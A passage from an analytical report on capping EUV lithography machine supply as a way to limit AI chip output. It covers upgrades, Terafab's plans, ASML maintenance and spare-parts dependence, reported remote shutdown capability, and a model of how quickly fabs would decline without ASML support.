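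High NA machines would not add much capacity for now. ASML will have shipped about 13 of them by the end of 2026. Even if each one replaced two low-NA passes on every layer it printed, all 13 would amount to only about 5 percent of the fleet's rated capacity. The risk would grow if a government limited only low-NA machines. Intel has already qualified some layers of its 18A process on both kinds of machine, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), so it can move those layers between them. ASML couldn't quickly build more High NA machines in place of low-NA ones, because Zeiss uses entirely different equipment to make the two sets of optics. Still, there is no good reason to leave High NA out of a limit.

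### Early orders and used machines

If chipmakers expected a limit, they would try to get machines before it started. ASML's capacity would restrict how many they could get. It has sold nearly all of its 2027 output and could not quickly build many more machines, however much customers offered. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the company could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid boom.

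The main danger is therefore a long gap between announcing a limit and enforcing it. A year's notice in 2027 would let ASML ship another 85 machines, increasing the number in use by more than a fifth. Chipmakers would also be more willing to accept machines before they had anywhere to install them, as Terafab apparently already is. They could then bring those machines into production over the following year or two, when the limit was supposed to be holding output down.

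ASML has faced questions about hoarding before, over its sales to China. Dassen said stockpiling was not the reason for an expected fall in those sales, because "systems that we ship are actually in a chips factory", according to Parameter's *asml stock surges on earnings beat while china concerns emerge*. This is only weak evidence that chipmakers would not hoard EUV machines, because the Chinese sales were of other equipment and a machine running in a fab can still have been bought early for fear of a ban.

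Resale is less of a problem for a worldwide limit than for a ban on one country, because a used scanner that changes hands adds to the world's capacity only if it had been idle. ASML sold 12 used lithography systems in the first quarter of 2026 and five in the second, but did not say what types they were. Resale could still change which companies use the scanners and which chips they make. Under a halt, a company making AI chips might offer a maker of phone chips more for a used scanner than it cost new, and the phone chip maker might accept. Owners could also move machines between their own fabs. In either case, the new site would need engineers who could reinstall the machine.

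### Upgrades and faster machines

Upgrades matter most in the bottom row of the table, where they provide all the growth. Chipmakers like them because they add capacity without more cleanroom space. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades was €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects €3.7 billion in the fourth, according to the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Between July and October, ASML raised its forecast for this business's growth for the year from over 30 percent to around 50 percent, mainly because of upgrades.

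Fouquet said on the July call that ASML had upgrades for every version of its low-NA machines, that customers were asking for more, and that new upgrades would follow in 2027 and 2028. If upgrades brought the whole fleet to 230 wafers an hour, the current speed of a new machine, its rated capacity would rise by about a third. The oldest machines probably can't reach that speed. But if ASML could no longer sell new machines, it would have a strong reason to assign more engineers to upgrades, and the model's 5 percent a year could be too low.

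A stronger light source is one way to make a scanner faster, because it delivers the required dose in less time. If a machine rated at 220 wafers an hour spends half its time exposing wafers and half moving them, doubling the power of its source would raise its speed to about 293 wafers an hour, a gain of a third. On a layer that needs twice the standard dose, the same change would raise the speed from about 147 to 220, a gain of half. The official ratings use the standard dose, so they understate what a stronger source adds to production of the finest layers, which need higher doses.

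A cap of 65 new machines a year would let the capacity added each year grow by nearly 60 percent between 2026 and 2031 if ASML meets its target for machine speed. The current model processes 230 wafers an hour. The NXE:3800F, which ASML will introduce in small numbers in 2027, will process 260, and ASML's target for 2031 is about 330. At that speed, 65 new machines would add about 21,500 wafers an hour of rated capacity, compared with roughly 13,500 for the 65 machines shipped in 2026. To keep added capacity at the 2026 level, a government would have to lower the cap to about 41 machines.

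High NA machines should also get faster. Their optics print only half of the standard field at a time, so the largest AI processors don't fit in a single exposure. A larger mask, 12 inches across, would solve this. In September 2026 Samsung and TSMC joined Intel in agreeing to the change, which could raise output by 40 percent, according to Ars Technica. Mask makers and the rest of the industry will have to adapt their equipment. ASML expects a pilot line in 2031 and volume production by 2033, so the change would not affect any of the paths to 2030, but it would matter a good deal for a limit meant to last longer.

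A better cap would limit the throughput added each year, measured in rated wafers an hour, and count both new machines and upgrades. This would deal with the NXE:3800F and most upgrades but would still miss some gains. For example, a new photoresist that needs a lower dose lets a scanner run faster with no change to the machine. A cap on the number of EUV exposures would cover that too. ASML has published totals of the wafers its customers exposed, so at least some of the data for such a cap exist. But it would restrict the use of machines that chipmakers already own, which is a much bigger intervention than refusing to sell them more.

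### More computing from the same wafers

Even a perfectly enforced cap on exposures would limit only the number of wafers, and designers can get more computing out of each wafer. Nvidia's H100 and B200 accelerators both use versions of TSMC's 4-nanometre process, and the H100's single die is about as large as each of the B200's two. Each B200 die is only slightly faster than the H100 with 16-bit numbers. But the B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, and at that precision each die performs more than twice as many operations a second as the H100 does in its fastest format, 8-bit. Many AI models run well at the lower precision, so they can get much more computing from the same area of silicon.

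If such improvements raised computing power per wafer by 30 percent a year, a fixed number of wafers would provide almost 2.9 times as much computing after four years. New machines and upgrades provide the same growth in the no-limit path. Total AI computing power could therefore keep rising for years after a halt.

Most of these improvements would happen with or without a limit, though. If a halt cuts the number of wafers made in 2030 by three-fifths, it also cuts the computing power made that year by about three-fifths, however good chip designs are by then. The cut in computing power would be smaller only if scarcity pushed designers to improve their chips faster than they otherwise would have.

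### What a limit would block: Terafab

Terafab shows how much planned growth depends on new machines. It has told equipment makers informally that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. Other reports give the date as 2032. Zafar (2026) reports in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* that Fouquet also takes the project's scale seriously and has compared its needs to those of fabs making millions of wafers a month.

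A million wafers a month would take 114 million EUV exposures a year at today's averages of 20 for a logic wafer and five for a DRAM wafer. That would require about 190 machines at Patel's figure of 590,000 exposures per machine a year, half as many as the world has now. The number would rise to between 250 and 325 with the exposures per wafer that Dassen expects in 2030. Machines twice as fast would halve these numbers, and they would also be lower if some of the memory were flash, which doesn't use EUV.

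Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, according to *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单* (吴, 2026), a Chinese summary of press reports. The reported order value of about $40 billion assumes $400 million a machine, which is a High NA price. A hundred machines would be almost a quarter of the EUV machines ASML ships from 2027 to 2030 on the no-limit path. If shipments were frozen at 65 a year, they would be nearly two-fifths, leaving 100 fewer for other chipmakers.

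The project ultimately aims for a thousand gigawatts of AI computing a year. A million wafers a month would supply only about 50 gigawatts a year, by Patel's wafer counts. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, a thousand gigawatts would take 3,500 machines, about nine times the present world total. Even with no limit, ASML could not build that many by the early 2030s, unless machines or chips became far more productive.

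A halt before mid-2027 would leave Terafab with no new EUV machines. A campaign to make ASML refuse to supply Terafab has the same aim. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would stop growing but keep their present output. A worldwide limit on shipments would therefore hurt newcomers most and protect the companies that already own machines, and those companies could charge more for their chips.

Musk has said that ASML will speed up its deliveries to Terafab, and he hopes for volume production in late 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite shipments to Terafab* calls that timetable "highly aspirational". If the project falls behind, Tesla may have Intel make its next chips instead. A halt on shipments would probably have the same result. It would stop Terafab from adding to the world's capacity, but Musk's companies could still bid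 for wafers from fabs that already have EUV machines.

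## What it takes to keep an EUV machine running

A halt on new machines would leave about 385 EUV machines in the world's fabs, and they would keep output steady only if they were maintained. Some parts wear out within weeks, others drift and need resetting, and a few may last as long as the machine. ASML and its suppliers do most of the maintenance, so a government that could stop them would have power over machines that chipmakers already own.

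### The light source

The parts closest to the exploding tin wear out fastest. The droplet generator melts tin in a small tank. Gas pressure then forces the liquid through a filter and a vibrating nozzle, which breaks the jet into droplets. At 50,000 droplets a second, a source uses roughly 400 grams of tin a day. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019), a set of ASML slides, put the generators' average run in customers' fabs at more than 700 hours, or about a month. On older models, engineers also had to stop the source to refill the tank, but the NXE:3400C, new in 2019, takes in tin while it runs. Today's generators may last longer than the 2019 ones, although the latest sources fire faster, at 60,000 droplets a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

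The collector mirror loses reflectivity as tin settles on it, which used to be a severe problem. On the NXE:3300B, an early model from 2013, the collector lost 0.6 percent of its reflectivity with every billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, it would have lost a tenth in under four days of firing, and replacing it took five days. On the NXE:3400B, the loss was down to 0.15 percent per billion pulses and the replacement took 28 hours. The NXE:3400C has a separate door for the collector, which cut the replacement time to less than eight hours.

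The mirrors have kept improving. Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* summarises a 2021 conference talk in which ASML reported that a mirror reflected 10 percent less light after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of continuous firing. A source fires only while the scanner is exposing a wafer, so reaching that many pulses takes longer than 46 days. The scanner also keeps working with a dimmer mirror. If exposure takes half the time spent on each wafer, 10 percent less light makes the scanner only about 5 percent slower, and the chipmaker can wait for a convenient time to replace the mirror.

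A source that fired half the time would lose nearly 40 percent of its light in a year at the 2021 rate of collector wear. If collectors now last well over a year, as Bits&Chips reports, they must now wear more slowly. ASML has been working towards a collector life of a trillion pulses, which such a source would reach in about 15 months.

Hydrogen makes these lifetimes possible. The source vessel contains hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, which slows the fast tin ions before they hit the mirror and carries away heat. Single hydrogen atoms also react with settled tin to form a gas, tin hydride, which the vacuum pumps remove. The hydrogen supply and the pumps therefore have to work whenever the source does. Fabs run vacuum pumps on many other machines, so their own technicians could probably maintain much of this equipment. The tin-catching hardware inside the vessel is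 more specialised, and ASML redesigned it for the NXE:3800E.

The laser that strikes the tin causes less trouble. It sits on the floor below the scanner and boosts its beam through four amplifiers in a row. In *The reliability of our products is key*, TRUMPF's head of laser service says the laser is able to run more than 99 percent of the time. TRUMPF trains ASML's engineers to do over 95 percent of the service jobs. TRUMPF's own specialists install the lasers, do the remaining repairs and give telephone advice within 30 minutes. ASML therefore can't fully maintain its machines without TRUMPF, and a chipmaker would need help from both companies.

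### Masks, stages and optics

A particle that lands on the mask can print the same defect in every field of every wafer. In 2019 ASML's machines added about one particle to the front of the mask per 10,000 wafers. At the speed Patel assumes, a machine now exposes 10,000 wafers in about six days. Chipmakers can protect the mask with a pellicle, a very thin film that holds particles away from the pattern. The light crosses the film twice, on its way to the mask and back, so a pellicle that transmits 88 percent on each pass leaves only 77 percent of the light. Some chipmakers may prefer to work without one for this reason.

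ASML's 2019 pellicles survived at least 10,000 wafers in tests with a 250-watt source. The NXE:3800E's source is about twice as strong, so its pellicles must withstand more heat. Maas and colleagues note that other companies supply them. A chipmaker can replace them without ASML's help.

The stages that carry the wafer and the mask start and stop for every field. Before shipping the NXE:3800E, ASML ran the machine's top module, which holds the mask stage, through more than 50 million cycles without a problem. If one cycle is one scan and a wafer has 96 fields, that is about 520,000 wafers, or a little under a year's work for a busy machine.

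Keeping an EUV machine precise is harder than keeping it moving. The NXE:3800E's specification allows layers printed on two different machines to be misaligned by at most 0.9 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. The projection mirrors warm up during exposure, which distorts the image slightly. Sensors in the wafer stage measure such distortions, and small actuators move the mirrors to correct them. Small deviations in temperature, vibration or alignment reduce the share of good chips, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). A badly adjusted machine can therefore keep exposing wafers at full speed while the fab must discard many of the chips.

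The last column of the table is an estimate, because neither ASML nor its customers have said exactly which jobs a chipmaker's technicians can do without ASML's help.

| Part | Published life or reliability | Supplier | Could a chipmaker replace it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator | Over 700 hours on average (2019) | ASML | Probably, if it had trained staff and new generators |
| Collector mirror | 10% dimmer after 46 days of firing (2021) | ASML | Probably, but resetting the source afterwards is harder |
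| Drive laser | Fit to run over 99% of the time | TRUMPF | Only in part |
| Vacuum and hydrogen systems | None found | Various | Pumps, probably; hardware inside the source, less likely |
| Pellicle | At least 10,000 wafers (2019 tests) | Other companies | Yes |
| Stages and sensors | Over 50 million test cycles (mask stage) | ASML and its suppliers | Some modules, but calibration needs specialists |
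| Projection optics | None found | Zeiss | No |

Even for the parts marked "probably", the chipmaker would still need someone to supply the replacement.

### Who does the work

ASML has two lines of service engineers. The first line works on the machines inside the fab. The second line analyses the machines' data, often remotely, and decides what the first line should do next. Edison Alameda, a second-line engineer, supports EUV machines from Chandler, Arizona. He starts at seven in the morning with the night team's report on the past 12 hours, and by eight he is preparing to brief the customer on the problems. If a fault is too hard for the first line, ASML brings in engineers who specialise in particular modules. Alameda specialises in positioning, which covers the stages.

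ASML's local engineers solve about 95 percent of problems, and its regional network helps with the rest. These engineers rely on ASML's parts, its library of past faults and colleagues in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe, so the figure doesn't show how many problems a chipmaker could solve without ASML. The 5 percent they can't solve probably include many of the worst faults.

An ASML scanner has more than 100,000 sensors and actuators, and the company uses their readings to predict failures and plan maintenance before a part breaks. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* says field engineers also use AI to diagnose machines. But ASML still considers EUV machines heavily dependent on human experts, because the machines are newer and more complex than its other products. Service also includes regular software updates. ASML's scanners run on millions of lines of its code, according to TNW's *Chip wars*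 (2024).

Chipmakers such as TSMC carry out part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts and have access to their machines' systems, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Bangkok Post. ASML also teaches customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines at training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and gives them manuals and software tools through an online portal. A large chipmaker therefore already has people who know the machines well, though they have always been able to call ASML when they couldn't solve a problem.

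In June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China, though the US government published no evidence. ASML denied ever having shipped one there and argued that the machines need such constant servicing that nobody could easily run one without its knowledge, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. ASML had an obvious interest in saying so, but Gilli and colleagues also conclude that having a machine would not give China the ability to maintain it, because much of the necessary knowledge comes from years of trial and error. TSMC or Samsung would start from a far better position, since their technicians have worked alongside ASML's for years.

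ASML's roughly 10,000 customer support employees look after thousands of machines, of which only about 320 were EUV machines at the end of 2025. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades that year, 26 percent more than in 2024, but this includes income from its older products. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the increase mainly to the growing number of machines, heavier use by some customers and more EUV upgrades. EUV probably accounts for a much larger share of ASML's support staff and service income than of its machines, because EUV machines are more complicated and their upgrades cost more.

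ASML's PAS 5500 scanners, some of which date from the early 1990s, show how hard long-term support can be even for the manufacturer. Nearly all of them are still in use, and ASML wants to keep them running until at least 2035. Suppliers have stopped supporting some of the electronics, and the engineers who understood the machines are retiring, so ASML has had to redesign components, recover old documentation and use reverse engineering. A chipmaker trying to maintain EUV machines on its own would face similar problems much sooner, with a far more complex product.

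### Spare parts and long stoppages

An idle machine can cost a chipmaker up to €100,000 an hour, according to Cursor's *Plans for the perfect pit stop*, so ASML stores spare parts near its customers. It meets more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Master’s student manages to make ASML spare parts supply chain 5 percent* describes a model of the network with 60 stock locations.

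ASML's planners also move parts between regions before anyone needs them. Dinalog's *Using AI to play a serious game of supply chain optimization* gives an example from software that ASML commissioned. Several failures have used up the spares of one part near customers in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so the software sends a spare to Singapore, where it can quickly reach either place. Moving a part in advance costs an eighth as much as rushing it to a customer.

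ASML reuses 90 percent of the parts that come back from customers and from its own factory. A worn module can return to the depots after repair, so an embargo that stopped repairs would reduce the supply of spares even if a chipmaker had stockpiled parts beforehand. Parts also change over time. In *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy*, Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues model how a manufacturer should introduce improved versions of components that fail often. A chipmaker without support would have only the versions already in its stock.

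Good average service can still leave some machines idle for a long time. Suppose a machine needs 100 parts a year and 99 of them arrive within a day. The last one could keep it idle for a week, because the machine can't run without it. ASML's customers complained about these rare but very long stoppages, and in 2017 the company began to change how it measured service and planned its stocks of parts and tools. After pilots, it introduced the new system worldwide in 2020. *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022) reports that the number of extremely long stoppages fell by 20 percent and estimates the benefit to the chip industry at €1.5 billion a year.

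At €100,000 an hour, €1.5 billion equals 15,000 hours of machine time. If avoiding a fifth of the stoppages saved that much, the remaining four-fifths still take up about 60,000 hours a year. These numbers are rough and cover all of ASML's machines. ASML achieved the improvement by planning its parts and tools better, not by making the machines more reliable, so many long stoppages must have happened because one necessary part or tool was in the wrong place.

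Some service contracts now limit how many deliveries of spare parts may arrive later than an agreed time. *Spare parts inventory control under a fixed-term contract with a long-down constraint* finds that the cheapest way to meet such a contract is to adjust the stock during the contract, holding more when few late deliveries are still allowed. A chipmaker building its own stockpile would have a harder task because it would have to guess years in advance which parts will fail. A large stock of collectors would not help if the chipmaker ran out of a small sensor.

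### How often the machines are fit to run

ASML's published availability figures have risen a good deal, but they don't all measure the same thing. In 2019 Fomenkov reported that light sources in customers' fabs were available more than 85 percent of the time over 13 weeks, excluding time spent on upgrades. ASML expected more than 90 percent from the NXE:3400C. Chen reported that availability ranged from 75 to 95 percent by mid-2021, so the worst machines were down a quarter of the time. Patel's more recent figure of 90 percent is an estimate for the low-NA fleet.

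The High NA machines are going through the same process faster. By July 2026 they had reached 84 percent availability, which is equivalent to 58 lost days a year. Van Gerven reports that ASML wants to reach 90 percent by the end of 2026 and eventually 93 percent, or 26 lost days. To get there, it is trying to reduce planned maintenance and unusually long interruptions, using what its engineers learned from the low-NA machines.

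Even 93 percent availability is hard to reach because the downtime of separate modules adds up. If a machine had ten modules, each available 99 percent of the time, and any one failure stopped the whole machine, it would run only about 90 percent of the time. TRUMPF's very reliable laser therefore can't keep the machine running if the droplet generator is down for lack of a part.

### Remote shutdown

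In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing only anonymous sources, that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two sources said US officials had privately expressed concern about what would happen to Taiwan's chip industry in an invasion. Two others said the Dutch government had asked ASML about the threat, and the company had assured officials it could disable the machines. They also said the Netherlands had simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

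ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not reply, according to the Taipei Times (2024). ASML also declined to comment to TNW, which called it uncertain whether the company had this power.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had hinted at something similar in a CNN interview the previous September. "If there is a military invasion you will render TSMC factory non-operable," he said. But he did not mention a remote switch, and an invaded fab could also stop running because it had lost its foreign suppliers.

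Bloomberg's account is plausible because its sources described a specific exchange between ASML and the Dutch government, but ASML had a reason to sound confident when officials asked what would happen to its machines in a war. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a shutdown. The report also leaves open questions that matter for a worldwide limit. It concerned Taiwan, so it doesn't establish that ASML could or would shut down machines in South Korea or the United States. Nor does it establish whether a chipmaker could prevent a shutdown, or whether ASML could reverse one without damage.

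A shutdown would stop healthy machines at once, and a chipmaker's spare parts and trained technicians would be of little use. If a government withdrew maintenance instead, machines would fail at different times, and the chipmaker could use its parts and technicians to delay the failures. A government could in principle aim for a particular level of output by choosing how many machines to shut down. Withdrawing maintenance would make output depend on which parts failed first and how many spares each chipmaker had.

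A shutdown would also have different political consequences from a refusal to send parts or engineers. A refusal withholds something ASML has yet to provide, whereas a shutdown disables machines that customers have already paid for. If ASML ever shut down the machines of a customer that was not under invasion, every other chipmaker would have reason to fear the same and to look for a way to prevent it.

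Bloomberg's sources also said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. They didn't say whether "quickly" meant days, weeks or months.

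## How long fabs could run without ASML

Nobody has published an estimate of how many months EUV machines would run without ASML. The most specific estimates are for DUV immersion scanners in China, which are simpler machines, and two of those estimates rely on the same unnamed expert.

### Published estimates

There is little evidence of how long EUV machines would run without ASML. Bloomberg's anonymous sources gave no figure, only the word "quickly". Andrew Buss of the market research firm IDC agreed with them in The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024), but also gave no figure. He thought ASML's advanced machines "would likely not last long without manufacturers' support", because keeping them going takes constant work.

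In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let ASML's licences to service its best DUV immersion scanners in China expire at the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* predicted that without maintenance and new parts the scanners "may become inoperable by 2025", but gave no basis for that date. ASML kept servicing machines in China, so the prediction was never tested. In November 2026 the Netherlands still had no general ban on servicing machines there, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

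The most specific figure comes from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It cites one unnamed chip manufacturing expert, who said that ASML's tools need maintenance by the company about every six months. The commentary also predicts that ending this maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's DUV immersion scanners in just a year. The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, repeated the six-month figure in an April 2026 report, but its only source is the CNAS commentary.

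Six months is a service interval, not an estimate of when a machine would fail. A scanner that misses a service becomes more likely to break or lose precision, but it may run for many more months. It may also stop sooner because of a fault the service would not have prevented. CNAS doesn't define "significantly degrade", which could mean that a tenth of the scanners stop or that most of them do. The interval also can't apply to EUV machines, whose droplet generators lasted only about a month on average in 2019.

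ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, expects DUV machines in China to keep running even if ASML stops servicing them. At an event in November 2026, he said someone else would immediately take over the work under another brand, according to *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026). He said this had already happened to some other toolmakers, apparently without naming them, and that their former customers still ran their fabs normally.

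### Fabs that lost their suppliers

No supplier has ever withdrawn support from a fleet of EUV machines. The nearest cases all involve other equipment.

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese memory maker, suffered the most sudden withdrawal. When the US Commerce Department barred exports to it in October 2018, its pilot line was making 5,000 usable wafers a month, and it was months away from full production of about 60,000. Staff of the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement. Two other American suppliers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled their engineers, and ASML's people left within days, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018).

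Jinhua planned to keep the pilot line running, but the Financial Times soon reported that production would halt by March 2019. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* attributes the halt to a lack of imported materials. UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker supplying Jinhua's technology, had also dissolved its development team, and more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it sent had gone home.

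Jinhua's line was therefore due to stop about five months after the ban. The fab was running out of materials and expertise, and these reports don't mention any failed scanners. If a government withdrew only ASML's support, TSMC or Samsung would still have plenty of both, so they should last longer. The stoppage was not permanent. In November 2022 Nikkei Asia reported that Huawei's engineers were helping Jinhua restart production, this time of logic chips for Huawei (Lu, *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*). In February 2024, more than five years after the ban, Jinhua won the American criminal case behind it (Bloomberg, *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case*, 2024).

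YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, lost its American suppliers' engineers in 2022 and survived. Its growth slowed after the United States blacklisted it and imports of key equipment stopped, according to TechPowerUp. But it remained a customer of ASML, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking* lists it as a buyer of the company's DUV scanners. YMTC's experience suggests that a working fab can survive losing some of its suppliers' engineers, but ASML still supported its scanners. Little is public about how well its American machines kept working.

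The rest of China's chip industry has also grown despite losing some service. By August 2024 the US government had barred American toolmakers from servicing their most advanced machines there, according to *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024). Two months later, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described Chinese companies as evading the sanctions. Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest foreign suppliers in 2024, up 66 percent from 2022 according to CNAS. The industry could grow by adding new machines even if some of its older ones were failing.

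There is hardly any public evidence about Russian fabs after 2022. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported on the trial of an engineer whom prosecutors accused of passing manuals from ASML and the chipmaker NXP to Russia. The engineer thought they would help set up a new chip factory. Specialists told NRC the information was fairly generic, so it probably would not have taught anyone to maintain an advanced scanner. Russia had almost no chip industry to begin with, and the case doesn't show how long its existing machines ran.

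Chinese fabs with DUV immersion scanners have the most experience of running with limited support. They had imported about 343 of these scanners from ASML by early 2026, roughly 270 of them NXT:1980i models, according to 虎嗅网, though some may no longer work. The fabs do the daily upkeep but depend on ASML to calibrate the core modules, trace difficult faults and repair parts. In July 2024, Dassen confirmed that ASML still had employees in Chinese customers' fabs, TrendForce reported. The fabs have shown that they can do much of the maintenance themselves, but they have not yet had to do all of it without ASML.

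### A simple model of decline

A model can show what different assumptions would mean for EUV. Suppose ASML withdraws all parts, engineers and remote help, and each month 10 percent of the machines still working develop a fault that nobody at the fab can repair. The share still working after *t* months is:

share working = 0.9^t

Of the roughly 385 machines in use at the end of 2026, about 205 (53 percent) would still be working after six months and 109 (28 percent) after a year. Over that first year, the machines would make 57 percent of their normal number of exposures.

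The 10 percent is an assumption, but it implies a fairly skilled chipmaker. A machine that is available 90 percent of the time is down for about 73 hours a month, which could be two stops of a day and a half each. If technicians can repair 95 percent of faults, the machine's chance of getting through a month with two faults is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, which leaves a 10 percent chance that it stays down. ASML's local engineers also repair 95 percent of faults, but they have the company's full support.

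A small change in that skill has a large effect. If the technicians could repair only 80 percent of faults, the fleet would lose 36 percent of its working machines each month, and half the machines would stop within seven weeks. If they could repair 99 percent, the fleet would lose 2 percent a month, and nearly four-fifths would still be working after a year.

The model treats failures as random. Neefs and colleagues modeled failing components across a fleet with a Markov process, in which the chance of the next event depends only on the present state. Treating failures as random suits a sensor that may break at any time, but not a part that wears out on a schedule. If every droplet generator lasted 700 hours, their ages were evenly spread and the fabs had no spares, every EUV machine in the world would stop within a month. The decline would therefore depend at first on how many short-lived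 parts the fabs had in stock, and the constant rate makes sense only while those parts last.

AI chips would be the last to run short. If AI uses a third of EUV capacity and could take over everyone else's share, enough machines would remain under the 10 percent model to sustain today's output of AI chips for about ten months. Wafers already in production would supply finished chips for some months after that.

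### How chipmakers could slow the decline

The table shows how much some of the chipmakers' options would change the result.

| Case | Monthly loss | Working after 6 months | Working after 12 months | Half stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 10% | 53% | 28% | 6.6 months |
| Three months of spares | none, then 10% | 73% | 39% | 9.6 months |
| Each stripped machine revives one other | 5% | 74% | 54% | 13.5 months |
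| Both | none, then 5% | 86% | 63% | 16.5 months |
| Technicians repair 99% of faults | 2% | 89% | 78% | 34 months |
| Technicians repair 80% of faults | 36% | 7% | under 1% | 1.6 months |

ASML already keeps some spares in depots near the fabs, and TRUMPF stores parts and tools for its lasers on site. If ASML withdrew without warning, Taiwan or South Korea might try to stop it from taking these stocks away. But a three-month stock of everything would be hard to assemble. If droplet generators lasted as long as they did in 2019, keeping 385 machines running for a year would take about 4,600 of them. Chipmakers could need fewer if they learned to recondition used generators or if today's last longer.

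Stripping stopped machines for parts could help more. If each stripped machine supplies enough parts to revive one other, the fab loses one machine for every two that fail, and the monthly loss falls from 10 to 5 percent. If each revived two others, the loss would fall to 3.3 percent, and 67 percent of the machines would still be working after a year. This works only if machines fail for different reasons, because a fab whose machines have all stopped for lack of droplet generators can't take a good generator from any of them. Parts from one model may not fit another, and many need careful calibration after the swap. TSMC, with perhaps 180 machines, would have far more chances to match parts than a company with a dozen.

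A fab could also run its machines less to slow the wear on parts. If it ran each machine half the time and this halved the rate of failures, 53 percent of the machines would still work after a year instead of 28 percent. But at half use they would make only 27 percent of the normal number of exposures, about the same as the 28 percent the fab would get by running its machines at full speed. Over the whole first year, it would make 37 percent of its normal exposures instead of 57 percent. After two years, however, output would be 14 percent of normal instead of 8 percent. A chipmaker that expected the withdrawal to last might accept this trade, and its output would then fall much faster at first than it would from failures alone.

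Chipmakers could try to hire ASML's engineers. Many would have little EUV work left after a worldwide withdrawal, and they already know the machines in the fabs where they were posted. AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* mentions reports that former ASML engineers in China have partly reverse-engineered its technology. Raising the share of faults that technicians can repair from 95 to 97.5 percent would halve the rate at which machines are lost. But some engineers would not move. Those whom UMC sent to Jinhua could have joined the company when their postings ended, and most went home. Engineers who did change employers would lose access to ASML's diagnostic data, and they would still need replacements for broken parts such as sensors.

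Other companies could supply or repair some parts. Neways, a Dutch electronics company, already takes apart, repairs and tests control units for ASML's scanners, according to its *Refurbishment of ASML lithography control units*. It works in partnership with ASML and says the job requires deep knowledge of the system. ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* describes how the company reconditions older machines and their parts in Taiwan and the United States as well as the Netherlands. Chipmakers might therefore find workshops for electronics and mechanical parts fairly soon, but they would have much more trouble with the droplet generators, which ASML makes itself, and with Zeiss's mirrors.

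### Machines that run but print badly

Counting only the machines that stop understates the loss, because a badly adjusted scanner can keep running while its yield, the share of chips that work, falls. 虎嗅网 points out that to prevent this, the owner has to recalibrate the scanner regularly and update its software when the manufacturing process changes.

Processor output would fall most, because processors need more EUV exposures than DRAM. If drifting scanners ruined an extra 1 percent of chips at every EUV exposure, a processor wafer with 20 exposures would lose 18 percent of its good chips, since 0.99^20 is about 0.82. At 2 percent per exposure, it would lose a third. A DRAM wafer with five EUV exposures would lose only about 5 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. Withdrawing service could therefore cut the supply of AI processors more than the supply of the memory they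 use, even if the same share of machines stopped in both kinds of fab.

Repairs would also take longer. If a machine is available 90 percent of the time and each repair starts to take three times as long, its availability falls to 75 percent. According to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, EUV machines had about that availability in 2019 with ASML's full support, partly because ASML kept stopping them for updates.

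These losses multiply. Suppose that after six months 53 percent of machines are left, their availability has fallen from 90 to 75 percent, and each EUV exposure ruins an extra 1 percent of processors. The output of good processors would then be 0.53 × (0.75 / 0.90) × 0.82, or 36 percent of normal. The 10 percent model alone would give 53 percent.

A fab could limit the damage by keeping its best scanners for the most demanding layers. It could also go back to an older process with fewer EUV layers and looser tolerances. Both would let it make more chips than it otherwise could, but the chips would be less powerful.

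### Rationing parts or refusing upgrades

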